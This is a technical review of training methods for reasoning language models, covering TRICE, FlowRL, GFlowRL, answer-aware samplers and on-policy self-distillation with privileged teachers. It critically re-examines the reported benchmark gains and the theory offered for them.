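| TRICE without the control variate | 67.8 | 68.0 | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 73.1 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| TRICE, human-written examples at the start | 76.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 86.6 |

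Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling, but their results support this only on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, rejection sampling scored 3.2 points higher than TRICE, which is about two standard errors with 1,319 test questions, and it matched the version of TRICE that started from human-written examples. TRICE's advantage on GSM8K was that it reached high training accuracy much sooner.

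TRICE's lead over rejection sampling on BIG-Bench Hard is also uneven. TRICE scored 99% to rejection sampling's 48% on a task about who is lying, and 92% to 48% on one about naming geometric shapes. These two tasks account for 3.5 of the 8.2 points between the two methods' averages.

Starting examples mattered here, as they had for Hu and colleagues. On multistep arithmetic, TRICE scored 2% when its starting prompt contained chains written by the model, and 59% when it contained three written by humans. A model trained to give the answer directly scored 49%. Sampling from the model's posterior doesn't produce a better procedure if the model's own chains follow a poor one.

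Voting added 7.6 points on GSM8K but only 0.3 on BIG-Bench Hard. The model that learned from human-written chains, without any filter on its own answers, gained the most from voting, at 15.2 points. Voting therefore seems to help most when individual chains are unreliable.

### A learned sampler that pasted in the answer

TRICE avoids training a sampler that sees the answer. Phan and colleagues had tried to train one with reweighted wake-sleep, which draws chains from q(Z|X,Y), weights each by p(Z,Y|X)/q(Z|X,Y), and trains both networks on the weighted chains. In some runs, the chains shrank until they were empty.

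The weights explain part of this. Each weight is the product of one ratio per token, and these ratios are usually below 1 because the sampler tends to draw tokens to which it assigns high probability. If the logarithm of the ratio averages −0.05 per token, a typical 20-token chain has a weight of 0.37 and a typical 100-token chain has a weight of 0.007. In theory, rare chains with very large weights offset these small ones, but a small batch seldom contains one.

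Careful tuning sometimes prevented the collapse, but then the sampler followed the prior almost to the end and gave the right answer regardless of the reasoning before it. In one run, its KL divergence from the prior was 0.61 for the reasoning and 42.5 for the final answer.

These numbers also show that the sampler was far from the posterior. The KL divergence of an exact posterior from its prior is −log p(Y|X), which is 6.9 for a question that the model solves once in a thousand attempts. A total of 43.1 would fit a question that it solves once in about five billion billion attempts. The sampler therefore pasted answers because it failed to reach the target, whereas in the arithmetic examples from Hu and colleagues, the target itself favored invalid text.

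### Training on chains from an answer-aware sampler

Zhou and colleagues encountered a similar shortcut, so they trained their sampler with forward KL. They tested this method on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their training set, Bespoke-Stratos-17k, has 16,710 mathematics and programming problems, each with a long solution written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview. The main baseline is distillation, which trains the same base model to imitate those solutions. They trained their own model on the same solutions plus one reasoning chain per problem from the answer-aware sampler.

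The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The mathematics score is an average over five competition-style tests. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

| Accuracy (%) | Distillation | With answer-aware chains | With chains written without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average | 51.35 | 55.72 | 48.18 |
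| LiveCodeBench, easy | 71.22 | 80.29 | 67.93 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 19.54 | 33.68 | 16.63 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 3.25 | 5.79 | 2.44 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.95 | 45.33 | 40.53 |
| MMLU-Pro | 63.03 | 65.53 | 61.49 |
| Average of the last five | 40.40 | 46.12 | 37.80 |

The average in the last row rose by 5.72 points, but about 90% of that came from LiveCodeBench, and programming was part of the training data. On the two tests outside the training domains, the gains were 0.38 and 2.50 points. Zhou and colleagues take these results as evidence of generalization because their model beat General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained with GRPO on other data. Plain distillation also beat General-Reasoner-4B on both tests, so most of that lead came from the stronger models' solutions.

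The 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with its mathematics average rising from 58.54 to 62.77. The 32-billion-parameter model's average rose from 70.34 to 72.01.

The new training set was twice as large as the baseline's, although Zhou and colleagues doubled the batch size to keep the number of updates equal. Extra data alone can't explain the gain, because adding chains written without the answer produced a worse model than distillation did. The answer's contribution is less clear. Without it, a model will often fail all eight attempts at a hard problem, leaving only wrong chains to choose from. The two samplers also differed in training, since the answer-aware one made ten passes through the data and the other made three. Drawing more chains without the answer, until as many problems had a correct chain as with the answer-aware sampler, would show whether the answer does more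 than reduce the number of attempts needed. The experiments on answer-aware self-distillation in the next section vary the teacher's information more directly.

The smaller experiments with all eight weighted chains followed the theory more closely and left out the original solutions. In these experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 45.41 on the mathematics benchmarks and 38.62 on the others, compared with 40.41 and 33.84 for distillation on the same 1,000 problems. Accuracy tended to improve as the number of chains per problem increased from 1 to 32. A tighter bound could explain this, but so could a larger and more varied training set.

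### FlowRL and its target

Hu and colleagues' balance loss reached long reasoning through reinforcement learning. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, replaced the base model's probability of the answer with a reward for correctness. One network writes both the chain and the final answer, so Z stands for the whole response in what follows. The loss for a response of n tokens is

w · (c(X) + (1/n) · log [q(Z|X)/p(Z|X)] − β · r̂(Z))²

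The terms are as follows:

- p is the initial model, which stays fixed, and q is the model in training.
- r̂ is the reward after the same normalization as in GRPO, within a group of eight responses.
- β sets how strongly the reward counts. The best value was 15.
- c(X) is an estimate of the log of the normalizer, from a small network that reads the question.
- w corrects for the fact that a slightly older version of q wrote the response.

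Without the factor 1/n, the loss would be zero when q(Z|X) is proportional to p(Z|X) · exp(β · r̂(Z)). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of 1/β has the same solution, so this target is not specific to GFlowNets. The target is also close to the posterior given a correct answer. If half the group is correct, r̂ is 1 for correct responses and −1 for incorrect ones, and the target multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(30), or about 10^13. This keeps the correct responses in their original proportions and removes nearly all the incorrect ones.

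Zhu and colleagues added the factor 1/n because gradients exploded on responses of up to 8,000 tokens. It changes the target to

q(Z|X) = p(Z|X) · exp(n · (β · r̂(Z) − c(X)))

Length now affects a response's probability. Suppose the initial model is right 36% of the time, and half of its right responses are one 500-token response and half are one 1,000-token response. The posterior gives each a probability of 0.5. Under the new target, wrong responses still have zero probability, and the exponent for the right ones must be positive for the probabilities to sum to 1. Solving for it gives the shorter response a probability of 0.34 and the longer one 0.66. If the initial model is right only 3.6% of the time, the longer response gets 0.87. The loss therefore favors long right answers, especially on hard questions, although a few hundred updates may not change the model much.

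### FlowRL's gains over reward maximization

Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with the reward-maximizing methods GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE++. The mathematics columns show average accuracy over six tests for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The programming columns show results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Pass@16 is the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

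| | Mathematics, 7B (%) | Mathematics, 32B (%) | LiveCodeBench, average (%) | LiveCodeBench, pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 52.7 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 56.3 |

The paper's abstract reports FlowRL's gains on the larger model, which were 10.0 points over GRPO and 5.1 over PPO. On the smaller model, the gains were 3.2 and 3.7 points. The smaller model did worse with FlowRL on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, where it scored 54.5% compared with 64.5% with GRPO.

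Some baselines look weak. GRPO lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, from 27.0% to 19.0%, and REINFORCE++ lowered the model's score on MATH500 from 52.5% to 44.4%. Reward maximization should not make a model worse at problems so close to its training data, so better tuning might have closed part of the gap.

Details unrelated to the target also had large effects. Without the correction w, FlowRL's average for the smaller model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, below all three baselines. This drop is nearly three times FlowRL's lead over GRPO.

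### Replacing the normalizer with noise

In *GFlowRL* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft, two of whom had worked on FlowRL, examined which parts of FlowRL mattered. They replaced the learned normalizer, c(X), with a new random number at every step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 to match the learned values. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 36.2% on mathematics with the random numbers and 35.6% with the learned normalizer. They conclude that the normalizer network had learned nothing useful.

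FlowRL's reward scaling makes this less surprising. Because r̂ averages zero within every group and the log-ratio per token is small, the value of c(X) that best fits a group is close to zero for every question, so the network has almost nothing to learn. The noise is also small next to β · r̂, which has a standard deviation of 15. If the responses come from the current model, adding the same constant to every residual doesn't change the expected gradient, apart from the effects of length scaling and clipping. The normalizer then mainly reduces noise, like the group average in GRPO. The test shows that this network wasn't needed, but it doesn't show whether FlowRL reached its target.

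The result did not carry over to the larger model, where noise lowered the average from 48.4% to 44.7%. Liu and colleagues also report 25.3% for a smaller model with a constant normalizer, barely above the untrained model's 23.0%. It is unclear why a constant should do so much worse than random values scattered around a constant.

Training was also severely unstable with the learned normalizer. In one FlowRL run of 421 steps, 55 had gradient norms above a million, while the norms for GRPO never exceeded 6.2. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the normalizer, which starts from random weights and trains for only a few hundred updates. But values with a standard deviation of 1 seem too small to cause such large gradients alone, and gradient norms from the noise variant would help locate the source. Gradient clipping may have kept the FlowRL run from collapsing. Liu and colleagues list a clipping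 limit of 1, and the smallest norm in the run was 158, so clipping would have scaled every gradient down to the same size.

### An estimate from the batch

GFlowRL, Liu and colleagues' own method, drops the network and averages over the group of responses that training has already sampled:

ĉ(X) = average of [β · r(Z) + log p(Z|X) − log q(Z|X)]

They describe this as an estimate of the log normalizer, but away from the optimum it estimates the evidence lower bound, which is smaller.

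The estimate still works as a baseline, because subtracting the average leaves each response's advantage over the others in its group. The update then closely resembles GRPO with a KL penalty, and Liu and colleagues themselves compare their estimate to GRPO's group average. In the paper, the estimate uses log-probabilities of whole responses and the loss uses averages per token, so the centering is exact only if the code puts both on the same scale. GFlowRL also clips each response's residual so that a few extreme responses cannot dominate an update.

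On mathematics, GFlowRL scored 40.9% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 50.4% with the 32-billion-parameter one, 5.3 and 2.0 points above FlowRL. On LiveCodeBench, it averaged 38.6%, with a pass@16 of 58.1%. It also trained stably on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. FlowRL failed to converge on either.

| Mathematics average (%) | Before training | GRPO | GFlowRL |
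|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 32.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | 38.3 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.5 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.3 | 82.4 | 83.4 |

The comparison on the two Qwen2.5 models is not quite like for like. The baseline scores are nearly identical to those Zhu and colleagues had already published. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight responses per question in training, while Liu and colleagues list 16, along with different sampling settings for the tests. If those settings apply to GFlowRL and the noise variant, both had an advantage unrelated to the normalizer.

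It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from clipping. Liu and colleagues report that removing clipping lowered accuracy from 40.9% to 37.0%. But they say all their ablations ran for 100 steps, and in another ablation the full method with its default settings scored 38.2%. If the unclipped model ran for only 100 steps, clipping may have added as little as 1.2 points.

DeepCoder-14B, an open programming model trained with an improved version of GRPO, is a tougher baseline. Liu and colleagues used its data and training schedule and compared ratings on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. GFlowRL reached 2048, DeepCoder 1936 and FlowRL 1904. FlowRL had beaten standard GRPO by 236 points with a seven-billion-parameter model, but here it was slightly behind the improved version. GFlowRL led DeepCoder by 112 points despite training for 400 steps rather than 600. A well-tuned reward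 maximizer can therefore match FlowRL, but it is unclear whether GFlowRL's lead comes from its target or its more stable updates.

### Diversity and the target distribution

The main argument for matching a distribution is that it preserves different ways of solving a problem. To test this, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the variety of responses to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the best baseline. On a similar scale from 1 to 5, Liu and colleagues report 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL.

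These ratings cover both right and wrong responses. FlowRL solved at most 24% of AIME problems at either model size, so most of the responses behind its score were probably wrong, and a model can be wrong in many different ways. Pass@16 is more informative because it counts only success. If FlowRL found a wider range of solutions, its lead should be larger with 16 attempts than with one. On LiveCodeBench, its lead over GRPO fell from 4.7 points with one attempt to 4.0 with 16, and its lead over PPO fell from 2.3 to 1.8. The additional variety did not help it solve noticeably more problems than we would expect from its higher average accuracy.

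*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that FlowRL still minimizes reverse KL and so can settle on a few kinds of response. The paper instead adds a term to GRPO that pulls the probabilities of the sampled responses toward the target. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss of pass@k at high k to continued training on problems that the model already solves. If so, stopping early on those problems might preserve variety without changing the objective.

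None of these benchmarks measures distance from a target distribution. Liu and colleagues measured it only in a synthetic test, where the target was a mixture of three Gaussians in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, about as many as in a typical language model run, GRPO had concentrated on one Gaussian, while GFlowRL covered several. FlowRL's samples were close to uniform, with or without the learned normalizer. FlowRL had beaten GRPO on reasoning benchmarks, but it was still far from this much simpler target.

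The same check is feasible for language models, because with a 0-or-1 reward, rejection sampling gives exact posterior samples. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter model answered correctly in 52% of its attempts at MATH500, so a few attempts would yield a sample for many of the problems. Comparing these samples with the trained model's correct responses, for example in length and choice of method, would show whether training had preserved the original proportions of different kinds of correct response.

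## Experiments that change what the teacher is shown

Zhou and colleagues' answer-aware sampler produced better training chains than one that was given only the question, but the two samplers also differed in other ways. On-policy self-distillation, in which a teacher and a student start as copies of the same model, allows a cleaner test. The teacher gets the question and a solution. The student gets only the question, writes a response, and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position in that response. The teacher's main advantage is its prompt, so researchers can replace the solution with something else and leave the rest of training unchanged.

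### The loss on one prefix

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the method, describes a training step. The student writes a response, which the original recipe cuts off at 1,024 tokens. The teacher reads this response without generating any text and, at each position, produces its own distribution over the next token. The loss at that position is the forward KL from teacher to student, which is the sum of p_T(v) · log(p_T(v)/p_S(v)) over all possible next tokens v.

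Training averages the loss over the response and updates only the student. The push on the student's score for a token equals p_T(v) − p_S(v), so tokens that the teacher finds more probable go up. Suppose the student has just written "so x = 7" and can continue in three ways:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Term in the loss | Push, plain loss | Push, clipped loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.376 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
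| "Wait" | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.090 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| Other | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.043 | −0.05 | +0.11 |

The last column reflects the usual practice of capping each token's term at a small value, here 0.05, so that no single token dominates. A capped term is constant, so it has no gradient. The term for "Therefore" is capped, and the remaining terms then lower that token's probability, even though the teacher favors it.

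### How a prompted teacher differs from the posterior

If the teacher followed the exact posterior p(Z|X,Y), Bayes' rule would fix its next-token probabilities:

p(next token|X, Y, prefix) = p(next token|X, prefix) · p(Y|X, prefix and token) / p(Y|X, prefix)

The last two factors compare the chance of eventually reaching Y with and without the new token. An exact posterior therefore makes "Wait" more probable wherever stopping to check would raise that chance.

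A teacher with the solution in its prompt predicts the text that usually follows a question and its solution. This text may be more confident, shorter or closer in style to the solution, whether or not these changes make a right answer more likely.

The size of the difference suggests that these side effects dominate. For a question that the model solves half the time, the exact posterior's KL divergence from the prior is only 0.7 over a whole chain. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that the divergence per token, averaged across ten models, was 0.108 with a full solution in the teacher's prompt and 0.016 with only the answer. Over 1,024 tokens, these come to about 111 and 16. An exact posterior would reach even 16 only on a question that the model solves about once in 13 million attempts. The comparison is rough, because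 the average includes wrong responses, on which an exact posterior would also differ more from the prior. But a solution to an unrelated problem should leave the posterior equal to the prior, and it produced a divergence of 0.054 per token.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explicitly target the posterior in *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (InTRO). They justify this target with the same gradient identity as TRICE, which holds when the chain determines the answer. Instead of sampling from the posterior, they approximate it by adding the answer to the prompt.

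For each problem, the model writes four responses, and InTRO trains only on those with the correct answer. At each position, it draws five candidate tokens and weights each by the ratio of its probability with the answer in the prompt to its probability without it. Averaging over the candidates gives the gradient of the forward KL above, except that InTRO caps the weights. InTRO is therefore close to on-policy self-distillation from a teacher whose only extra information is the answer, restricted to correct responses.

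That restriction complicates the theory because the correct responses are already exact posterior samples, so the token weights move the model past the posterior and toward responses that have higher probability under the prompted model. The baseline RAFT++ also trains on correct responses, but without these weights. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, RAFT++ raised the average over six mathematics tests by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and InTRO scored a further 1.5 to 3.1 points higher, often with shorter responses. Learning from posterior samples helped, but the theory doesn't explain InTRO's further gain.

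Zhu, Liu and colleagues also estimated the true posterior in a small test with 1,000 sampled chains. The posterior's KL divergence from the prompted model was about 2.3, which they interpreted as substantial consistency. That interpretation seems generous, because the posterior's divergence from the unprompted model is also 2.3 on a question that the unprompted model answers correctly one time in ten. On any easier question, the unprompted model would be the better approximation.

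### Right, wrong and unrelated references

If students improve by learning the posterior, they should benefit when the teacher is shown the right answer, and they should learn chains that lead to a wrong answer when it is shown that instead. They should learn nothing when the teacher is shown a solution to another problem. The 2026 experiments contradict much of this, though their results also conflict with one another.

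In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that this was not a hint. They trained Qwen3 models, which have a "thinking" mode that can be turned on or off. When it is on, the model writes a long exploratory chain before it answers. On the AIME 2024 competition, an eight-billion-parameter model with thinking off scored 28.5% before training, 45.0% after training with a teacher shown solutions to the same problems, and 55.8% after training with a teacher shown solutions to other problems.

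Their controls used the four-billion-parameter model, with thinking turned off for both teacher and student. The table shows the model's average score across three competitions: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Teacher's reference | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 18.7 |
| Right solution | 23.1 |
| Right answer only | 15.3 |
| No reference | 0.8 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1 |
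| One algebra solution, the same for every question | 28.5 |
| The same algebra solution with an error | 29.6 |
| The sum 1 + 1, worked out | 4.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |

Showing the teacher the same algebra solution for every question worked better than showing it the right solution to each question, even when the algebra solution contained an error. The teacher still needed a substantial piece of mathematics in its prompt, as the last two rows show. Ichihara and colleagues ran each condition only once, so small differences between rows mean little.

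The strangest result is in the "no reference" row, where accuracy fell almost to zero. The teacher had the same weights, the same mode and essentially the same prompt as the student, so training should have left the student unchanged. The clipped loss may be responsible, because once the student has drifted a little, clipping can push it further from the teacher. If so, a good reference helps in this setup partly by preventing damage from the training itself.

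In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) varied whether the reference solution was correct while keeping it relevant to the problem. A 35-billion-parameter model wrote a right and a wrong solution to each training problem, and the teacher, a four-billion-parameter model, was shown one or the other. On text problems, the student gained 1.95 points either way. On problems with images, it gained 3.69 points from right solutions and 2.98 from wrong ones. Correctness mattered more on the image problems for supervised fine-tuning, which copies the solutions directly. Its gain fell from 2.06 points with right solutions to 0.93 with wrong ones.

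To see why, they compared the directions in which different references push the student's token probabilities. On the image problems, the directions for a right and a wrong solution to the same problem had a cosine similarity of 0.72, close to the 0.77 for two right solutions. Replacing only the final answer barely changed the direction, with a similarity of 0.98. A solution to another problem had a similarity of 0.34 and pushed the probabilities much less. The student therefore seems to have learned from the method in the reference and hardly at all from the answer.

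However, the answer had little chance to affect the results under this design. In 69% of the rollouts, the student reached the 1,024-token limit before stating an answer. The wrong solutions were also probably near misses, since the larger model had solved every problem at least once.

Li and colleagues tested putting wrong answers in the teacher's prompt without a solution. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with right integer answers, and to 42.2% or 40.8% with wrong ones, depending on how they were chosen. OLMo-3-7B-Think, from a different model family, fell from 63.5% to between 57% and 59% with both right and wrong answers. These results are hard to reconcile with learning a posterior over chains that lead to Y.

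### Why the studies disagree

Two other studies found smaller differences between references. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, wrote six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace, and compared teachers shown these versions with a teacher shown no reference. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared short hints with full solutions and bare answers. The table shows changes in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points.

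| Study and setting | Right solution | Right answer only | Wrong answer or solution | Another problem's solution | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, thinking off for both | +4.4 | −3.4 | | +7.4 | −17.8 |
| Li and colleagues, five models, same mode for both | +0.9 | −3.7 | | −0.7 | |
| Radevski and colleagues, problems with images | +3.7 | | +3.0 | | |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on for the teacher only | +3.1 | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
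| Tian and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, thinking on for the teacher only | +3.2 | +3.3 | | | |

Whether the teacher had thinking on explains much of the disagreement. In the last two rows, a teacher with thinking on scored responses that the student wrote with thinking off, so the student could learn from the teacher even without a reference. Li and colleagues tested this directly on three Qwen3 models. With thinking on at evaluation, the models averaged 53.5% before training, 56.2% after training with full solutions, and 55.4% after training with no reference, so training without a reference produced about 70% of the gain.

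The right solution still helped in some experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B scored about two points lower when the teacher was shown another problem's solution instead of the right one, whereas Ichihara and colleagues got better results with another problem's solution. The difference may come from how much room the model had to improve. Zhang and colleagues tested with thinking on, where the model already scored about 80% on their problems. With thinking off, a model has much more to gain from any prompt that makes it reason longer. SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, scored 2.0 points higher with a full trace than with no reference after 50 training steps, but by step 100 every version had fallen below the untrained model.

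Tian and colleagues found that showing the teacher more detail did not consistently help. With the four- and eight-billion-parameter models, showing only the answer scored within 0.2 points of showing the full solution. A hint of about 18 tokens that named only the type of problem beat the full solution by 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively, averaged over three training runs. The smallest model did 1.8 points worse with the answer alone than with the full solution, perhaps because it could not reconstruct the steps.

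Differences of this size should be interpreted with caution. Robert and Qader point out that an AIME test has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three percentage points. They also note that Qwen models, which most of these experiments used, can improve even when the training signal is random.

### The imitation gap

A student can also get worse by copying a better-informed teacher. Robert and Qader trace this problem, the imitation gap, to robotics. Imitation produces poor behavior when the teacher acts on information that the student cannot recover. A driving program that sees only camera images can learn from one that knows the exact position of every car, though, because the images reveal those positions.

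In reasoning, the teacher's behavior may depend on already having the answer. Suppose a student's first attempt at a problem is right 60% of the time, and it then checks its work half the time. A check repairs three quarters of wrong attempts and leaves right ones alone. Accuracy is

0.6 + 0.4 · 0.5 · 0.75 = 75%

A teacher that can read the answer in its prompt might check only 10% of the time without losing accuracy. A student that copies this rate scores 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.1 · 0.75 = 63%.

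Training on an exact posterior would have the opposite effect and make the student check more often. After a right attempt, samples from the posterior would include a check half the time, as before, because checking makes no difference to the outcome. After a wrong attempt, they would always include one, because only a check can lead to the right answer. A student that cannot tell its right attempts from its wrong ones learns the mixture of the two, so it checks 70% of the time and its accuracy rises to 81%. The harm in this case comes from how a prompted teacher writes, rather than from conditioning on the answer.

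In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found such harm in all five thinking models they trained with full solutions. Average scores fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The best control used a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, for a Qwen3-1.7B student. Training raised the student's average from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher was given no solution, but lowered it to 35.0% when the teacher was given one. The training responses had the same length limit in both cases, so short responses alone can't explain the loss.

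Training hurt performance mainly when the models were allowed long responses. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the trained models did as well as before or better. With limits of 32,000 or more, they did the same or worse, and their responses were shorter. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

Kaur and colleagues also examined individual tokens. In one response that reached the right answer, the larger teacher, when shown the solution, gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. If the teacher's probability were an exact posterior under the student's own probabilities, writing "but" would have had to cut the chance of success by that factor, yet the response succeeded. After training with this teacher, the student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.9. Training with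 the same teacher without showing it a solution left the rate at 3.8.

Checking and accuracy fell together in these results, but Kaur and colleagues say they have not established cause. Two later findings make it less likely that the drop in checking simply caused the drop in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues removed the training loss at words such as "wait" and "but", using short responses with thinking off. The student used these words about as often as before, and its accuracy did not improve. Li and colleagues found that when both teacher and student had thinking on, Qwen3 models lost 2.8 points of accuracy on average but their responses became 18% longer, so fewer tokens cannot explain that drop. Li and colleagues used the clipped loss, while Kaur and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two directions of KL.

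The simplest remedy is to turn thinking off while the student writes its training responses. For Qwen3-4B, Kaur and colleagues measured an average of 59.1% before training, 53.2% after training with thinking on, and 59.0% after training with it off. Thinking was on in all three tests. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports the same pattern, with losses of 8 to 11 points when thinking was on during training. Turning thinking off during training avoids these losses but, in these experiments, brings little benefit.

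Another remedy is to adjust the teacher's internal activations, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Steering the Teacher*. One adjustment discourages references to the hidden solution, and the other encourages reconsideration. The student learns from the adjusted probabilities. In tests on AIME and HMMT, accuracy was higher than with ordinary self-distillation, and the student reconsidered its work about as often as the base model did. It also no longer exceeded the base model in how often it cited a solution it could not see. Robert and Qader instead show the teacher a critique that keeps the student's correct steps and rewrites only the wrong ones. This approach scored 5.3 points higher than one in which the teacher sees the standard solution. Because the critique depends on the student's own attempt, it gives the teacher less reason to change steps that were already right.

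### Information, reasoning mode or regularization

The gains have three rival explanations. The student may learn something about the problem from the reference. Training may switch the student into a more thorough way of reasoning that it already had. Or training the student to match a copy of itself may act as regularization, making small, safe changes whatever the reference contains.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for the switch in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*. They compared the plain and clipped losses with thinking mode off. With the plain loss, Qwen3-1.7B moved closer to its teacher, its responses shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With the clipped loss, all three of their models moved away from their teachers and improved. The largest model's score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, and its responses more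 than doubled in length. Their cap was far smaller than 0.05, so nearly every token that the teacher favored lost its gradient, as "Therefore" did in the example above.

They then trained students to move away from the teacher by replacing the target with one proportional to p_S²/p_T, so the results could not come from copying the teacher's knowledge. When the teacher's prompt contained unrelated solutions, the three models reached 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% within 30 steps. With relevant solutions, their best scores were 41.0%, 67.1% and 73.8%.

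The same three models already scored 50.2%, 72.7% and 75.8% in Kaur and colleagues' tests with thinking on and no extra training. The sampling settings differ a little, but He and colleagues seem mostly to have recovered an ability the models already had with thinking on. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' gains were largest on problems that Qwen3-1.7B never solved in four attempts with thinking off but solved 62% of the time with it on.

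Longer responses alone were not enough to raise scores substantially. When the teacher's prompt contained only an answer that matched the student's own, training away from the teacher lengthened Qwen3-1.7B's responses from 3,900 to 32,700 tokens but improved its best score by only about two points.

The switch explains less of Radevski and colleagues' results on problems with images. The student in those experiments was an instruction-tuned model, and an unrelated solution had little effect on its token probabilities. Its largest gains, 11.8 points with correct solutions and 11.1 with wrong ones, came on problems that the larger model could solve and the student usually could not. References written by the student's own base model helped much less than those from the larger model. Information about how to solve problems seems to have transferred from the larger model to the student, although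 the final answer contributed almost nothing.

Wrong solutions hurt supervised fine-tuning more than self-distillation, presumably because self-distillation only adjusts probabilities on text that the student wrote itself. This is consistent with regularization. But regularization should work with almost any reference, and in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments physics solutions, the sum 1 + 1 and an empty reference all made the student worse. A safe constraint on training also would not cause the drop that Li and colleagues saw when they applied self-distillation to a model fresh from supervised fine-tuning. The model's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 2.0%, and the share of responses in the required format fell from 89% to 3%.

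For Qwen models, the best-supported explanation is a change of reasoning mode, with a smaller contribution from the content of relevant solutions. The results are strong evidence against the idea that students learn from the answer itself, but weaker evidence against the idea that they learn the posterior, because the prompted teachers were so far from it. A fairer test would use a teacher that follows the Bayes formula for each token. For short chains, one could build this teacher by completing each prefix many times, with and without a candidate token, and counting how often the answer is correct.

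## Tests on unseen inputs: sampler error and averaging

The claim that a chain sampler generalizes by model averaging implies both that the sampler stays close to the posterior on new questions and that averaging over its chains then gives better answers. Either can be true without the other. A sampler far from the posterior may still produce chains whose most common answer is right, and averaging changes nothing if every chain leads to the same answer.

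### Three gaps between a sampler and its target

For one input, let π be the exact posterior, q* the closest distribution to it that the sampler's family can represent, and q the distribution that the trained network actually produces. The error then splits into two parts:

KL(q‖π) = KL(q*‖π) + [KL(q‖π) − KL(q*‖π)]

The first term on the right is the approximation gap, which remains even after optimizing for that input alone. The bracketed term is the amortization gap, the extra error from using one network for every input.

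In 2018, Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps on variational autoencoders for small images. They found q* by optimizing the approximate posterior separately for each image. The table gives the gaps on training images, in natural-log units, for a Gaussian posterior with independent dimensions.

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
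| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, one bit per color channel) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

Amortization caused more of the error on harder images. A larger recognition network reduced the amortization gap on the clothing images to 3.09, but this was also measured on training images. On held-out clothing images, the approximation gap stayed about the same, while the recognition network overfitted more than the model that generates the images. The larger network overfitted so much that it did clearly worse on held-out images than a smaller one with a more flexible posterior.

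Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, call this loss on new data the amortized inference generalization gap. It is the bracketed term averaged over new inputs, for a network that already matches q* on every training input. Unlike the amortization gap, which can occur on training data and shrinks with more network capacity, the generalization gap appears only on new data, and a more flexible posterior does not remove it.

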